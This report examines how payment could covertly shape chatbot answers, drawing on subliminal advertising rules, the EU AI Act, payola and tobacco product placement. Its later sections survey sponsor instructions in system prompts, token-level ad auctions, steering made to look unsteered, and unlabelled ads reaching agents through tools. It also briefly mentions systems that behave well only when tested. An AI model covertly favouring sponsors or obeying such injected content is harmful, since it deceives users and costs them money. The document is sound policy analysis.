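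The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) found that Network Ten broke the rules against subliminal advertising during the ARIA Music Awards on 28 October 2007. The network flashed sponsors' logos for fractions of a second while introducing the nominees. The sponsors included KFC, Toyota and Telstra Bigpond, according to iTnews' *Channel Ten guilty of subliminal ads* (2008). ScreenHub's *ACMA* reports that the regulator received several complaints, and Media Watch, a programme on the public broadcaster ABC, exposed the practice. ACMA proved the breach by slowing the recording down and going through it frame by frame, according to Marketing Mag's *Ten breached rules with subliminal ads*.

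ACMA announced its finding in October 2008, almost a year after the broadcast, and gave the network a warning. According to iTnews' *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads*, it then told Media Watch that a two-frame flash was near the threshold of awareness, and so illegal, but that a three-frame flash was legal. Australian television shows 25 frames a second, so a broadcaster could comply with the code by lengthening a flash from 0.08 to 0.12 seconds.

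The FCC has also permitted the technique. Time reported an emergency exception for a Midwestern station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, where police wanted to get a message to a serial killer known as BTK. The message didn't bring him in, and police didn't catch him until 2005.

### Does the technique work?

Subliminal messages probably work a little, in laboratories, on people who already want something. In 1996 Charles Trappey pooled 23 studies of subliminal messages and consumer choice and found an average correlation of about 0.06. If half the participants saw a hidden message for a product and half of all participants chose it, a correlation that size would mean that 53% of those who saw the message chose the product, against 47% of the others. A six-point difference would be valuable to an advertiser if it carried over to shops, but Trappey concluded that the effect was negligible,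 and a few badly designed studies could produce an average this small.

Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus published a more careful test in 2006, in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*. They flashed the name of a soft drink, Lipton Ice, for 23 thousandths of a second while students did an unrelated task on a computer. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The flashes made thirsty students more likely to choose Lipton Ice but made no clear difference to students who weren't thirsty. In a second experiment, they made some students thirsty with salty sweets and found the same pattern. So the hidden message didn't make anybody want a drink, though it may have influenced which drink thirsty people chose.

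Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues later found the effect only in people who didn't already drink the brand out of habit, and found that warning people about the flashes weakened it. These experiments were small and came from overlapping groups of researchers. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce several well-known findings about priming (influencing people with cues they barely notice). Ornes wrote in 2008 that new research suggested subliminal advertising "could very well work". That was reasonable at the time but looks optimistic now.

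None of these results comes close to what Vicary claimed. In a laboratory, everyone sits at the same distance from the screen and looks at the right spot at the right moment. In a cinema or a living room they don't, so a flash too short to notice will often not register at all, and one long enough to register with everybody will be visible to many of them.

### Why there were so few cases

The list of breaches may be short because the rules deterred advertisers, because advertisers had no use for the technique, or because people used it without getting caught.

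Cinemas help to separate the first two. The American bans of 1958 applied to broadcasters, and the FCC has no authority over films, so advertisers could still use the technique in cinemas, Vicary's own medium. If they had wanted it and only the rules had held them back, we would expect them to have moved it there, as cigarette companies moved from television to magazines and billboards. They don't seem to have done so. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, from the American advertising agencies' trade body, the 4A's, says there is no evidence of wide use anywhere. The agencies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and cinema owners could have feared bad publicity or a prosecution for deception. But a company that believed the technique could raise sales by half would probably have taken the risk.

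Undetected use is harder to rule out, because hidden messages are meant to go unnoticed. Before home video recorders, hardly anyone could have checked a broadcast frame by frame. However, every hidden message has to pass through editors, agencies and clients, and over several decades some of them would have talked. The two best-known cases were also discovered quickly, one through a viewer and the other through Media Watch, even though both flashes were very short. If the practice had been at all common, I would expect more known cases.

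The rules probably had some effect in 1958, when a few stations were experimenting with subliminal advertising and might have kept going for a while. After that, they mostly prohibited something hardly anyone wanted to do, so they are poor evidence about whether a ban on paid mentions by chatbots would hold. Sellers have an obvious reason to pay for a recommendation from a chatbot that people trust, so a ban would face the kind of pressure that tobacco rules did.

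Regulators could settle a subliminal advertising case from the recording alone, because the offence was in the pictures, but a recording of a chatbot's answer can't show that someone paid for it.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain practices outright. They have been illegal since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament then had the ban extended to manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text also covers systems that distort people's behaviour without anyone intending it.

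Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have made;
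- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted decision and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

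The ban applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and to deployers, who use it in their work. OpenAI is presumably both for ChatGPT. An advertiser that pays for a mention but doesn't control the chatbot is probably neither, so this ban wouldn't cover it, though one worded like Quebec's would.

The Commission's guidelines give examples of subliminal techniques that would have been familiar in 1958, including images that flash too briefly to register, sounds too quiet to notice and pictures hidden inside other pictures. But they also describe subliminal influence more broadly, as influence where a person is unaware of it, of how it works or of its effects. Some of their examples don't depend on the limits of the senses, such as drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another.

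Manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. No human has to intend this, since a model may pick up manipulation from its training data or learn it because it gets rewarded. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot that makes things up by accident doesn't normally count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and taken precautions, but a system that behaves well only while being tested can.

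The distortion of a person's decision must be substantial. To judge this, the Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which regulators ask how a practice would affect an average consumer and don't have to prove that it changed anyone's purchase. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. If a system tailors its messages to one person, regulators may consider the effect on that person instead of an average consumer, an approach that would suit chatbots.

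**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it accumulates. The guidelines' example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes large losses. In another example, a chatbot's advertisements use hidden visual cues or users' emotional dependence to push people into seriously harmful financial decisions.

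Advertising remains legal under the Act, whose recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) treat it as a legitimate practice that isn't manipulative "in itself". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by lawyers at the firm Covington, this also applies to advertisements that AI personalises to a user's preferences, as long as they don't use a prohibited technique. The Commission gives an example of manipulative advertising in which a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them a higher price when they are most likely to buy.

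The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mostly by how open the influence is. A language course that uses subliminal techniques is acceptable if learners know about them and freely agree. So the guidelines would allow some of the flashes that broadcasting rules prohibit, and might forbid some visible influence.

### Who enforces Article 5

Each EU country has to designate authorities to enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. Network Ten got a warning, whereas these authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €1.4 billion.

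The countries were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, acknowledges delays in setting up the national arrangements. It also added prohibitions to Article 5 on child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, but none on advertising. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

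### Visible, but not recognised as paid

Most of the older rules plainly don't apply to paid mentions in chatbot answers. A person who asks a chatbot which kettle to buy consciously reads the name of the one it recommends, but doesn't know that the kettle's maker paid for the mention. Playing the answer back slowly, as ACMA might do to check a broadcast for subliminal images, would not reveal the payment.

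The British wording fits paid recommendations better, since someone who mistakes one for impartial advice is hardly "fully aware" of what has happened. But the wording applies to broadcasting, where British regulators have separate rules for paid placement in programmes, so even there it would take an unusually broad reading to cover paid recommendations.

Article 5(1)(a) is the most promising of these rules, and a paid mention could meet several of its conditions. Two examples show where the rule is likely to fail. In one, a chatbot recommends a €40 kettle because the kettle's maker paid, when it would otherwise have recommended an equally good one for €30. In the other, it recommends an investment fund that pays commission and charges two percentage points more a year than a similar fund.

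| Condition | The kettle | The fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system in use | Met | Met |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met if the payment is hidden | Probably met if the payment is hidden |
| Distorted decision | Met if the buyer would otherwise have chosen differently | Met if the saver would otherwise have chosen differently |
| Significant harm | Not met | Possibly met |

The second row is arguable, though I think the operator would probably lose the argument. The operator could say that every word about the kettle was true, and that leaving out a payment isn't the same as giving false information. But the Commission accepts that accurate information can mislead. It also describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them, which is close to a definition of an undisclosed paid mention.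 A later section covers experiments on whether users notice paid mentions.

The harm condition is the main obstacle. The kettle buyer loses €10. If ten million people each lose €10, the chatbot's operator and its advertisers have cost the public €100 million, but that total may not meet the condition, because the Commission wants the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". By contrast, someone who invests €10,000 in the fund for 20 years and earns 3% a year instead of 5% ends up with about €18,100 instead of €26,500. A regulator could fairly call that loss of €8,400 significant.

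Small losses might also add up for one person. Someone who buys 100 things a year on a chatbot's advice, and pays €3 too much each time, loses €300 a year, and the guidelines tell regulators to consider cumulative effects. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, similarly argues that chatbots that remember earlier conversations could manipulate someone for a long time, through covert influence combined with users' trust and their tendency to treat the chatbot as a person. But a regulator would have to reconstruct years of one person's purchases and show what they would have bought otherwise, which seems unlikely for cheap products such as kettles.

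The AI Act separately requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. According to Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, this duty generally covers chatbots that recommend products in online shops. But users who read "You are interacting with an AI system" still don't know who paid for the recommendation.

EU consumer law looks better suited to ordinary purchases. It already prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to change what an average consumer buys, even if they do not cause significant harm.

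## What happened when paid placement in films and broadcasts was restricted?

Cigarette brands largely disappeared from popular American films after tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to stop paying to have them shown, but characters kept smoking. American law lets record companies pay radio stations to play songs if the stations announce the payments, but record companies have repeatedly paid in secret. European broadcasters may take money for placing products if they show viewers a notice, but many viewers overlook it.

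Paid placements in films and broadcasts are the closest precedents for paid mentions in a chatbot's answers. In both, someone pays to change the content itself, and the audience doesn't recognise that the change was paid for.

### Payola

Payola is secret payment to a broadcaster for playing a record or promoting something on air. In the 1950s disc jockeys chose much of what American radio played, and record companies paid some of them in cash, gifts or co-writing credits on songs. In 1959 a House subcommittee that had been investigating rigged television quiz shows turned to the record business, and its hearings on payola opened in February 1960. By then Alan Freed, one of the most famous disc jockeys of the period, had lost his jobs in New York. In 1962 he pleaded guilty to commercial bribery, an offence under state law, and paid a $300 fine.

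Federal law already required a station to say who had paid for a programme. But the disc jockeys had taken the money personally, so a station that had received none of it had no payment to announce. Congress closed this gap in September 1960. Under what is now section 507 of the Communications Act, the person who pays and the person who accepts must both tell the station before the broadcast, and section 317 requires the station to tell its listeners. The FCC says concealing the payment can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The station must also use "reasonable diligence" to find out about such payments from its employees and the people it deals with, according to the U.S. Code's *Announcement of payment for broadcast*.

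The law lets a record company pay a station to play a song, as long as the station announces the payment. The FCC has waived this requirement for films made mainly for cinemas, so an American station can broadcast a film full of paid placements without mentioning them.

Record companies kept paying stations, often through independent promoters. The largest cases were those Eliot Spitzer brought as New York's attorney general in the 2000s. Sony BMG paid $10 million and Warner $5 million to settle in 2005, and Universal paid $12 million and EMI $3.75 million in 2006. These settlements totaled about $31 million, roughly a quarter of 1% of what Americans spent on recorded music in a year. In 2007 four radio groups, including Clear Channel and CBS Radio, paid $12.5 million to end an FCC investigation.

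Spitzer's investigators had the companies' emails, including one in which a promoter at a Sony label asked a Connecticut station what it would take to get the band Audioslave on the air that week. Ordinary listeners don't have this kind of evidence, but the FCC asks anyone who complains to explain why they believe somebody paid and to attach any documents that show it.

Some of the other penalties involved news programmes. A Las Vegas television station paid a $115,000 penalty for running car dealers' commercials as news reports, according to Radio Ink. The FCC proposed a fine of $13,376,200 against Sinclair, a large owner of television stations, because some of its stations had aired unlabelled sponsored stories about a cancer institute, Broadcast Law Blog reported. Sinclair settled in 2020 through a $48 million agreement that also covered other matters.

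Payola has probably not gone away. After a *Rolling Stone* article suggested that it was still common, an FCC commissioner asked the major labels about their practices, according to Broadcast Law Blog. In February 2025 the FCC warned stations against making musicians play free concerts in return for airplay (Gilley, 2025, *FCC Enforcement Advisory Issued Regarding Payola and the Sponsorship Identification Requirements*). There is no good estimate of how much the 1960 law reduced payola, because a song that a station plays for money sounds like any other song.

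The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1979 that payola, the practice of paying stations to play records, did little harm. Stations can't play every record, and the company that expects a record to sell has the most reason to pay for airtime. Banning such payments also favours big record companies over small ones, because big companies have other ways of promoting their music. The argument is weaker where listeners take a station's choice as a sign of quality, because payment makes that sign less reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice depends on its judgement far more than a radio listener depends on a disc jockey's.

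### Cigarettes in films

Tobacco companies had cigarette endorsement contracts with Hollywood stars and studios between 1927 and 1951, according to the companies' own files (Lum, Polansky and colleagues, 2008, *Signed, sealed and delivered*). By the 1980s, companies were paying for their products to appear in films. Philip Morris paid about $42,000 to put Marlboro in *Superman II* and $350,000 to put Lark in the James Bond film *Licence to Kill*. In a 1983 letter, Sylvester Stallone agreed to use Brown & Williamson's tobacco products in at least five films for $500,000.

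The tobacco industry promised in 1990 to stop paying for placement. The 1998 settlement made that promise enforceable in court by state attorneys general, which is why Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)* describes the agreement as reaffirming an earlier prohibition. The section "Prohibition on Payments Related to Tobacco Products and Media" (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) bars the companies from giving anything of value to have tobacco used or shown in a film or television programme. The ban covers only paid placement, so directors can still show cigarettes if nobody has paid for it.

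Elaina Bergamini, Eugene Demidenko and James Sargent (2013) counted the appearances of tobacco and alcohol brands in the 100 biggest box-office hits of each year from 1996 to 2009, 1,400 films in all. Alcohol companies had only their industry's own code to restrain them.

| | Tobacco | Alcohol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on paid placement | Settlement enforceable in court | Industry's own code |
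| Brand appearances, 1996 to 2009 | 500 | 2,433 |
| Change in appearances per year | From 54 to 98 before 2000 to 22 after 2006 | Little change overall |
| In youth-rated films | Screen time for tobacco fell by 42% | Brand appearances rose from 80 to 145 a year |

The reported fall in tobacco brand appearances is 7% a year, but the counts suggest a more sudden drop. According to Reuters, tobacco brands appeared between 54 and 98 times a year before 2000. Four such years, one with 98 appearances and the others with at least 54, account for at least 260 of the 500 appearances, which leaves at most 24 a year for the following decade. That is hardly more than the 22 a year after 2006, so most of the fall probably came within a year or two of the settlement.

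The comparison with alcohol rules out explanations that would apply to both products, such as directors losing interest in real brands or studios giving up on placement deals. It can't rule out other explanations specific to tobacco. Smoking was becoming less respectable, and health campaigners were pressing the studios to drop it. The researchers also formed their hypothesis after collecting the data, which weakens the evidence. Still, the end of the payments explains a sudden fall more easily than a gradual change in attitudes does.

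The same figures suggest that voluntary rules work poorly. Tobacco brands still appeared at least 54 times a year six to nine years after the industry's own promise, though some appearances were surely unpaid. Alcohol brands increased in films rated for children despite the alcohol industry's code. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a later study found alcohol brand placements had nearly doubled over 20 years.

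### Did the ban on payments reduce smoking on screen?

Much stronger claims rest on a second study from Sargent's group. Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues (2016), in *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies affect how...*, timed the smoking in 2,134 films, mostly from 1988 to 2011. The average smoking scene contained 81 seconds of smoking in 1999 and 19 seconds in 2000, and stayed at about that level afterward. They concluded that most of the time Hollywood characters had spent smoking was due to paid placement.

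That is hard to reconcile with how rarely brands appeared. In 1999, 79% of films had smoking, with about 7.8 smoking scenes each, or around 620 scenes per 100 films. Brands appeared at most 98 times a year. Even if every appearance was paid for and in a different scene, only about 16% of scenes would have contained paid placements. If the other 84% had always averaged 19 seconds, the paid scenes would have needed nearly seven minutes of smoking each to bring the overall average up to 81 seconds. Either companies were also paying for a lot of smoking with no visible brand, or something else changed in 2000. A change in how the researchers timed scenes would also produce a sudden drop like this one, though their two coders agreed closely.

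A CDC count rose while theirs fell. *Smoking in Top-Grossing Movies* (2010) counted 1,612 tobacco incidents in leading films in 1998, 3,967 in 2005 and 1,935 in 2009. The 1998 figure is uncertain because researchers watched only that year's top 50 films and multiplied the result by 2.7 to match a larger sample used later. But the 2005 figure is higher than that of any year from 1991 to 1997, when companies were freer to pay for placement. The CDC researchers also counted a new incident each time a cigarette left the screen and came back, so fast editing could raise their count without adding any smoking time.

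There is therefore good evidence that fewer brands appeared, but only weak evidence that the payment ban itself reduced smoking on screen. *Trends in U.S. Movie Tobacco Portrayal Since 1950* found that tobacco content peaked around 1961 and had been declining since, long before the settlement.

This matters for health because smoking in films probably leads people to start whether or not a brand is visible. The CDC report found that young people who saw a lot of smoking in films were at two to three times the risk of starting, compared with those who saw little. As with other tobacco advertising, teenagers already drawn to smoking may seek out such films. Brands also have an effect of their own. *Efforts to Secure Nicotine and Cannabis Product Placements in Popular Media* cites a 2022 study which estimated that removing branded cigarettes from the screen would cut cigarette purchases by 2%.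 That would be a large effect for a single channel, since a comprehensive advertising ban seems to achieve a reduction of 5 to 7%.

### Why characters still smoke

Film-makers have reasons to show cigarettes even when no one pays them to. The Center for Tobacco Control Research and Education's *Why are Branded Cigarettes in Streaming Media?* (2026) examines the Netflix series *Stranger Things*, which shows real cigarette brands despite the payment ban. A real brand makes the 1980s setting more believable and can help characterize the person who smokes it. Cigarettes also give actors something to do with their hands, and directors like the look of smoke and flame.

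The settlement binds only the manufacturers that signed it, so other companies, including e-cigarette makers, are also free to pay for placements. Internal documents show that three vaporiser makers, Ploom, Pax and Juul, sought placements in popular media.

*Tobacco in Films* (Adibah, Page and colleagues, 2025) found tobacco in 77 of the 152 top films of 2024, or 51%, up from 41% in 2023 and about the same share as in 2009. Tobacco incidents rose by 43% in a year, to 2,858, mostly because more films showed tobacco. The paper compares 37 incidents per film in 2024 with 14 in 2023, but the 14 is an average over all films and the 37 only over films with tobacco. Among films with tobacco, the average rose from 34 to 37.

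Tobacco depictions in television series vary more from year to year, since one programme can dominate the count. Truth Initiative's *Lights, Camera, Addiction* found tobacco in seven of the 15 shows most popular with Americans aged 15 to 24 in 2023. Depictions in those shows fell from 890 to 252, but *Stranger Things* and some other shows that had featured tobacco heavily had no new season that year. Among shows that young people binge-watched, the share with tobacco rose from 64% to 70%.

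Streaming also keeps old films in circulation. *The Lord of the Rings: The Fellowship of the Ring* came out in 2001 and returned to cinemas in 2024. Adibah and colleagues counted it as a 2024 release, and among those with tobacco it was the one that the 15- to 17-year-olds they surveyed had watched most often. It has 60 tobacco incidents, most of them presumably hobbits smoking pipes, which tobacco companies are unlikely to have paid for. A payment ban has no effect on films like this one, or on older films for which companies did pay.

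### Placement with conditions

The European Union allows product placement under conditions. Its directive on audiovisual media at first prohibited placement in principle and listed exceptions; since a 2018 amendment, it permits placement unless a specific rule forbids it. The main rules are these:

- News, current affairs, consumer affairs, religious and children's programmes may not contain placement.
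- Nobody may place tobacco products, e-cigarettes or prescription medicines.
- The sponsor may not influence the programme in a way that affects the broadcaster's editorial independence.
- The programme may not directly encourage people to buy the product or give it "undue prominence".
- The broadcaster must tell viewers about the placement at the start and end of the programme and after each advertising break.

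Countries may waive the notice for programmes that the broadcaster neither made nor commissioned, such as an imported film.

Undue prominence is a matter of judgement. Showing a detective drinking from a branded coffee cup is probably acceptable, but having the detective stop to praise the coffee probably isn't. The conditions are designed for products that can stay in the background of a story, and a chatbot's paid mention usually can't, because the recommendation is the content. When someone asks which kettle to buy and the chatbot names one that a company paid to promote, it directly encourages a purchase, and a notice wouldn't make that acceptable under the European rules. The exclusion of consumer affairs programmes is even more relevant to chatbots, because those programmes also offer shopping advice.

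Britain has allowed product placement on commercial television since February 2011 but excludes a longer list of products, including alcohol, gambling and unhealthy food. Broadcasters must show a "P" logo for at least three seconds at the same points in a programme.

Brands can appear often on screen even where paid placement is banned. *Exposure to tobacco, alcohol and ‘Junk food’ content in reality TV programmes* covered programmes broadcast in Britain in 2019 and 2020 and found alcohol branding in 122 episodes, close to half of the total. Peroni beer alone appeared 101 times. The researchers divided the programmes into short intervals and found tobacco brands in two of them, compared with 479 for alcohol brands. These counts don't establish any breach, because people on reality television can drink branded beer without being paid to, so a regulator can't identify paid placements just by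 counting how often brands appear.

### Do viewers notice the notice?

Disclosures often fail to make viewers recognise paid placement as advertising, and a logo alone works worst. Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens (2015) tracked the eye movements of 149 people while they watched a television programme that contained brand placement. Some saw a "PP" logo, some a sentence stating that the programme contained product placement, and some both. The combination was best at making people recognise the placement as advertising and the logo alone was worst, largely because of where people looked. In Belgium, Tina Tessitore and Maggie Geuens (2013) found that a "PP" symbol did little by itself, because few viewers noticed it or knew what it meant.

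How long the notice stays up matters too. In an earlier experiment with 116 people, Boerman and her colleagues compared no notice with notices of three seconds (Britain's minimum) and six seconds. The six-second notice did more to make viewers recognise the sponsored content as advertising and think critically about it.

In both experiments, the notices also improved people's memory of the brand, which sponsors may like. Viewers who recognised the advertising tended to like the brand less, so the overall effect on sales could go either way. The experiments were small, and people watched a short clip with little to distract them, so viewers at home probably notice fewer logos. The results are a reason to use a plain sentence rather than a symbol, and to show it for long enough to read.

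### How anyone could prove a payment

The proof of payment in these cases came from written records. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, leaked Brown & Williamson's internal files, including Stallone's letter, which the press reported on in 1994. Spitzer's investigators obtained the record companies' emails. Secret deals leave records because the payer needs to know what it is buying. A company that pays $350,000 for its cigarettes to appear in a film will want a written promise and a way to check afterwards that they appeared.

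A company that pays for a placement in a film can check that it appears, because a film has a fixed script and everyone sees the same version. Regulators, rivals, health groups and researchers can check too. Bergamini and her colleagues needed only copies of 1,400 films to make their counts, and anyone who doubts the counts can watch the films again. A radio broadcast disappears unless someone records it, but stations keep logs of what they play.

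Nobody can tell from the films whether companies paid for any of the 22 tobacco brand appearances a year that remained after 2006. According to the CDC report, health bodies have recommended that a film's producers certify that nobody connected with the production received anything of value for showing tobacco. The producers know whether anyone did, and it would be easier to punish a false certificate than to find a secret contract.

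A chatbot generates a new answer for each person, so there is no fixed script or public copy. An operator that sold paid mentions would still have to keep some record of them, at least to bill advertisers.

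## How can payment change what a chatbot says?

Payment can change a chatbot's answer through the text the model receives, how the software picks each word, the model's training, or edits to the finished answer. Most methods of selling space inside an answer exist only in research papers. But advertisements already reach AI agents through outside tools, and the simplest method, an instruction in the system prompt, works on most models researchers have tried. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen recommended a sponsored flight over a much cheaper one more than half the time.

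### Instructions and inserted text

The cheapest way for an operator to favor a sponsor is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Wu and colleagues used lines such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", followed by a list of airlines. The operator needs no new software and can change the list every day. The model writes a single answer, and nothing in it shows which parts the sponsor influenced.

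Advertisers may find instructions in a prompt unreliable, because such instructions don't fully determine what the model writes. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given an advertisement in their prompt often omit or alter the brand name.

The operator can instead add advertisements after the model has written its answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate software places ready-made advertisements in the gaps between passages, without changing the chatbot's sentences. The platform can check each advertisement beforehand and label it as advertising. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, and the software estimates how well each category fits each gap, so no advertiser sees the conversation. Readers can skip these advertisements as easily as ChatGPT's box.

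*PILA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that also starts from a finished answer but rewrites it to include the advertisement. An operator can attach this software to a chatbot that runs on another company's model without changing that model. The reader sees one continuous text, but the operator has both the original and the rewritten answer. If it kept them, comparing them would show exactly what the payment changed.

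### Auctions for a paragraph or a word

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed selling an answer piece by piece. For each piece, which might be a paragraph, their segment auction works like this:

1. The software fetches advertisements that are relevant to the question, much as a chatbot fetches web pages.
2. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the advertisement's relevance to get a score.
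3. It draws a winner at random, with chances in proportion to the scores.
4. The model writes the paragraph so that it mentions the winner, with a link.
5. The winner pays, for each click, the lowest bid that would still have won that draw.

The meal-kit company and the kitchenware shop in the earlier example scored 2.7 and 2.0. With those scores, the meal-kit company would always win an ordinary auction, but it wins this one 57% of the time. If the shop doubles its bid from $4 to $8, its chance of winning rises from 43% to 60%. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different brands, and the effect of a higher bid shows up only over many answers.

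In tests, running a separate auction for each paragraph raised more money than choosing several advertisements together, but it moved the text further from an answer without advertising. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) adds ordinary material, such as a Wikipedia page, to each auction, so some paragraphs can carry no advertisement.

An auction can also work on single words. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which every advertiser supplies its own language model and a bid. At each step, the auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), weighted by the bids. Suppose an airline's model gives the word "Maui" a 60% chance and a resort's model gives it 10%. If both bid the same, its chance is 35%. If the airline bids $3 and the resort $1, the word gets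 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. The software draws a token using the averaged probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Dütting and colleagues, who worked at or with Google Research, designed this method for space set aside for commercial content, where it would produce a joint advertisement that a reader could skip. They add that it could merge models' output in other contexts. If one of those models were the chatbot, advertisers would be bidding to influence its answer. A newer design, *Token-Level Advertising* (2026), treats the text as if one hidden advertiser were writing it, and after every word it updates each advertiser's odds of being the writer. It charges an advertiser when a word raises its odds and refunds some money when a word lowers them.

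Lin and colleagues change the probabilities without holding an auction at each word. Their software picks advertisements that suit the question, then monitors the model's output. If the model starts to write a sponsor's brand name on its own, the software raises the scores of the tokens that would complete it, and stops when the name is finished or the model writes something else. Adding 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 20, so a 2% chance would rise to 29%.

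A small module decides how strongly to steer the model toward a brand name. Its training rewards it when the chosen words are ones the model already ranked highly, so a steered answer looks like one the model might have given anyway, and a single answer gives a reader almost no evidence of steering. But the software logs each completed brand name with its billing details, so the operator would know which mentions it had charged for.

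### Training on commercial goals

An operator can also train the model to write answers that earn money. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, describes one way to do this. The model receives the user's question and profile, candidate advertisements and the advertisers' bids. It writes several answers, and a second model predicts how likely the user is to click on each advertiser in each answer. An answer that mentions a company bidding $3, with a predicted click rate of 4%, is worth 12 cents. Training then makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring answers, and the researchers repeat the cycle with new feedback.

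The score also includes a penalty for breaking rules about how to insert advertisements, but it doesn't measure whether the advice is good. The system instead protects the user by limiting how far the trained model may drift from the original. Zhao and colleagues tested the system in a simulation where language models played the users.

*NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers training material for the same purpose, in the form of 58,999 answers that incorporate advertisements. Language models wrote all but 623, which came from sponsorship messages in YouTube videos. Each answer links the question to the brand through a shared outlook, a shared style, a similar standard of workmanship, or the user's emotions, with the product presented as relief. The emotional link is close to what Senator Markey warned of, since a chatbot may know a good deal about how its user feels.

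Both systems still give the model the advertisement as text each time, so the operator could log it. A company could leave less evidence by training a model to favor one brand. The prompts would then not contain the sponsor's name, and the evidence would be in the training data and the contract. This kind of advertising would be awkward to sell, because the operator would have to retrain the model whenever the sponsors changed.

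### Commissions on sales

Travel sites and shops often earn commissions on what they sell, at rates that vary by supplier. These commissions can change a chatbot's answers only if the operator puts the rates or sponsors into the prompt, trains the model on revenue, or keeps whichever version of the chatbot earns most. The last can change answers without anyone intending it. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that companies compare versions by how many visitors book, and a chatbot that talks people into a worse hotel with a higher margin can do as well on that test as one that finds them a better hotel.

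Liu tried to measure the effect with simulated travellers. One model was given the commissions and wrote sales messages for trips. A second model read each message as a traveller would, and a fixed formula turned its impressions into a decision. The same simulated traveller also read a bare factual description of each trip for comparison. The sales messages raised acceptances by 7.69 percentage points (a net 11 of 143 cases) with one model as the reader, and by about 3 points with another.

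The figure probably overstates the effect of commissions. The comparison text contained no sales language, so any sales pitch, even one without a commission, would produce part of the difference. Liu also picked cases where the traveller was close to changing their mind, while many real travellers would stick to their choice whatever the message said.

Salvi and colleagues found a much larger effect in two experiments with 2,012 people in total. According to Liu, they randomly marked a fifth of the books in an online shop as sponsored. People chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time through ordinary search, about what chance would produce, and 61.2% of the time through a chatbot. This shows that an operator could steer its customers, but Liu says nobody can currently measure whether a particular travel chatbot does.

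### Paid tools that an agent consults

An AI agent, a chatbot that can act for its user, often gets information from outside programs called tools. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's model picks a tool and sends it a request, and the tool's reply becomes part of the text from which the model writes its answer. If a shopping tool lists a product first because somebody paid, the agent may recommend that product.

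The chatbot's operator may get none of this money and may not know about it. OpenAI could keep its promise that its advertisements do not affect answers, and an outside tool's advertisement could still affect them.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such advertisements in November 2026. Of 101,363 tool servers that anyone could query, 579 (0.57%) showed signs of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements when called. The true number is higher, because nearly 160,000 servers required a login. The search also found 173 advertising networks aimed at chatbots and agents, so many companies expect this market to grow.

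Only 9.3% of the advertisements shown to the agent carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. The tools' operators had inserted most of the advertisements that the researchers could trace, usually as affiliate links, which earn a commission when somebody buys. In other experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, agents were less likely to choose an item labelled as sponsored, so operators have a reason to leave the label off.

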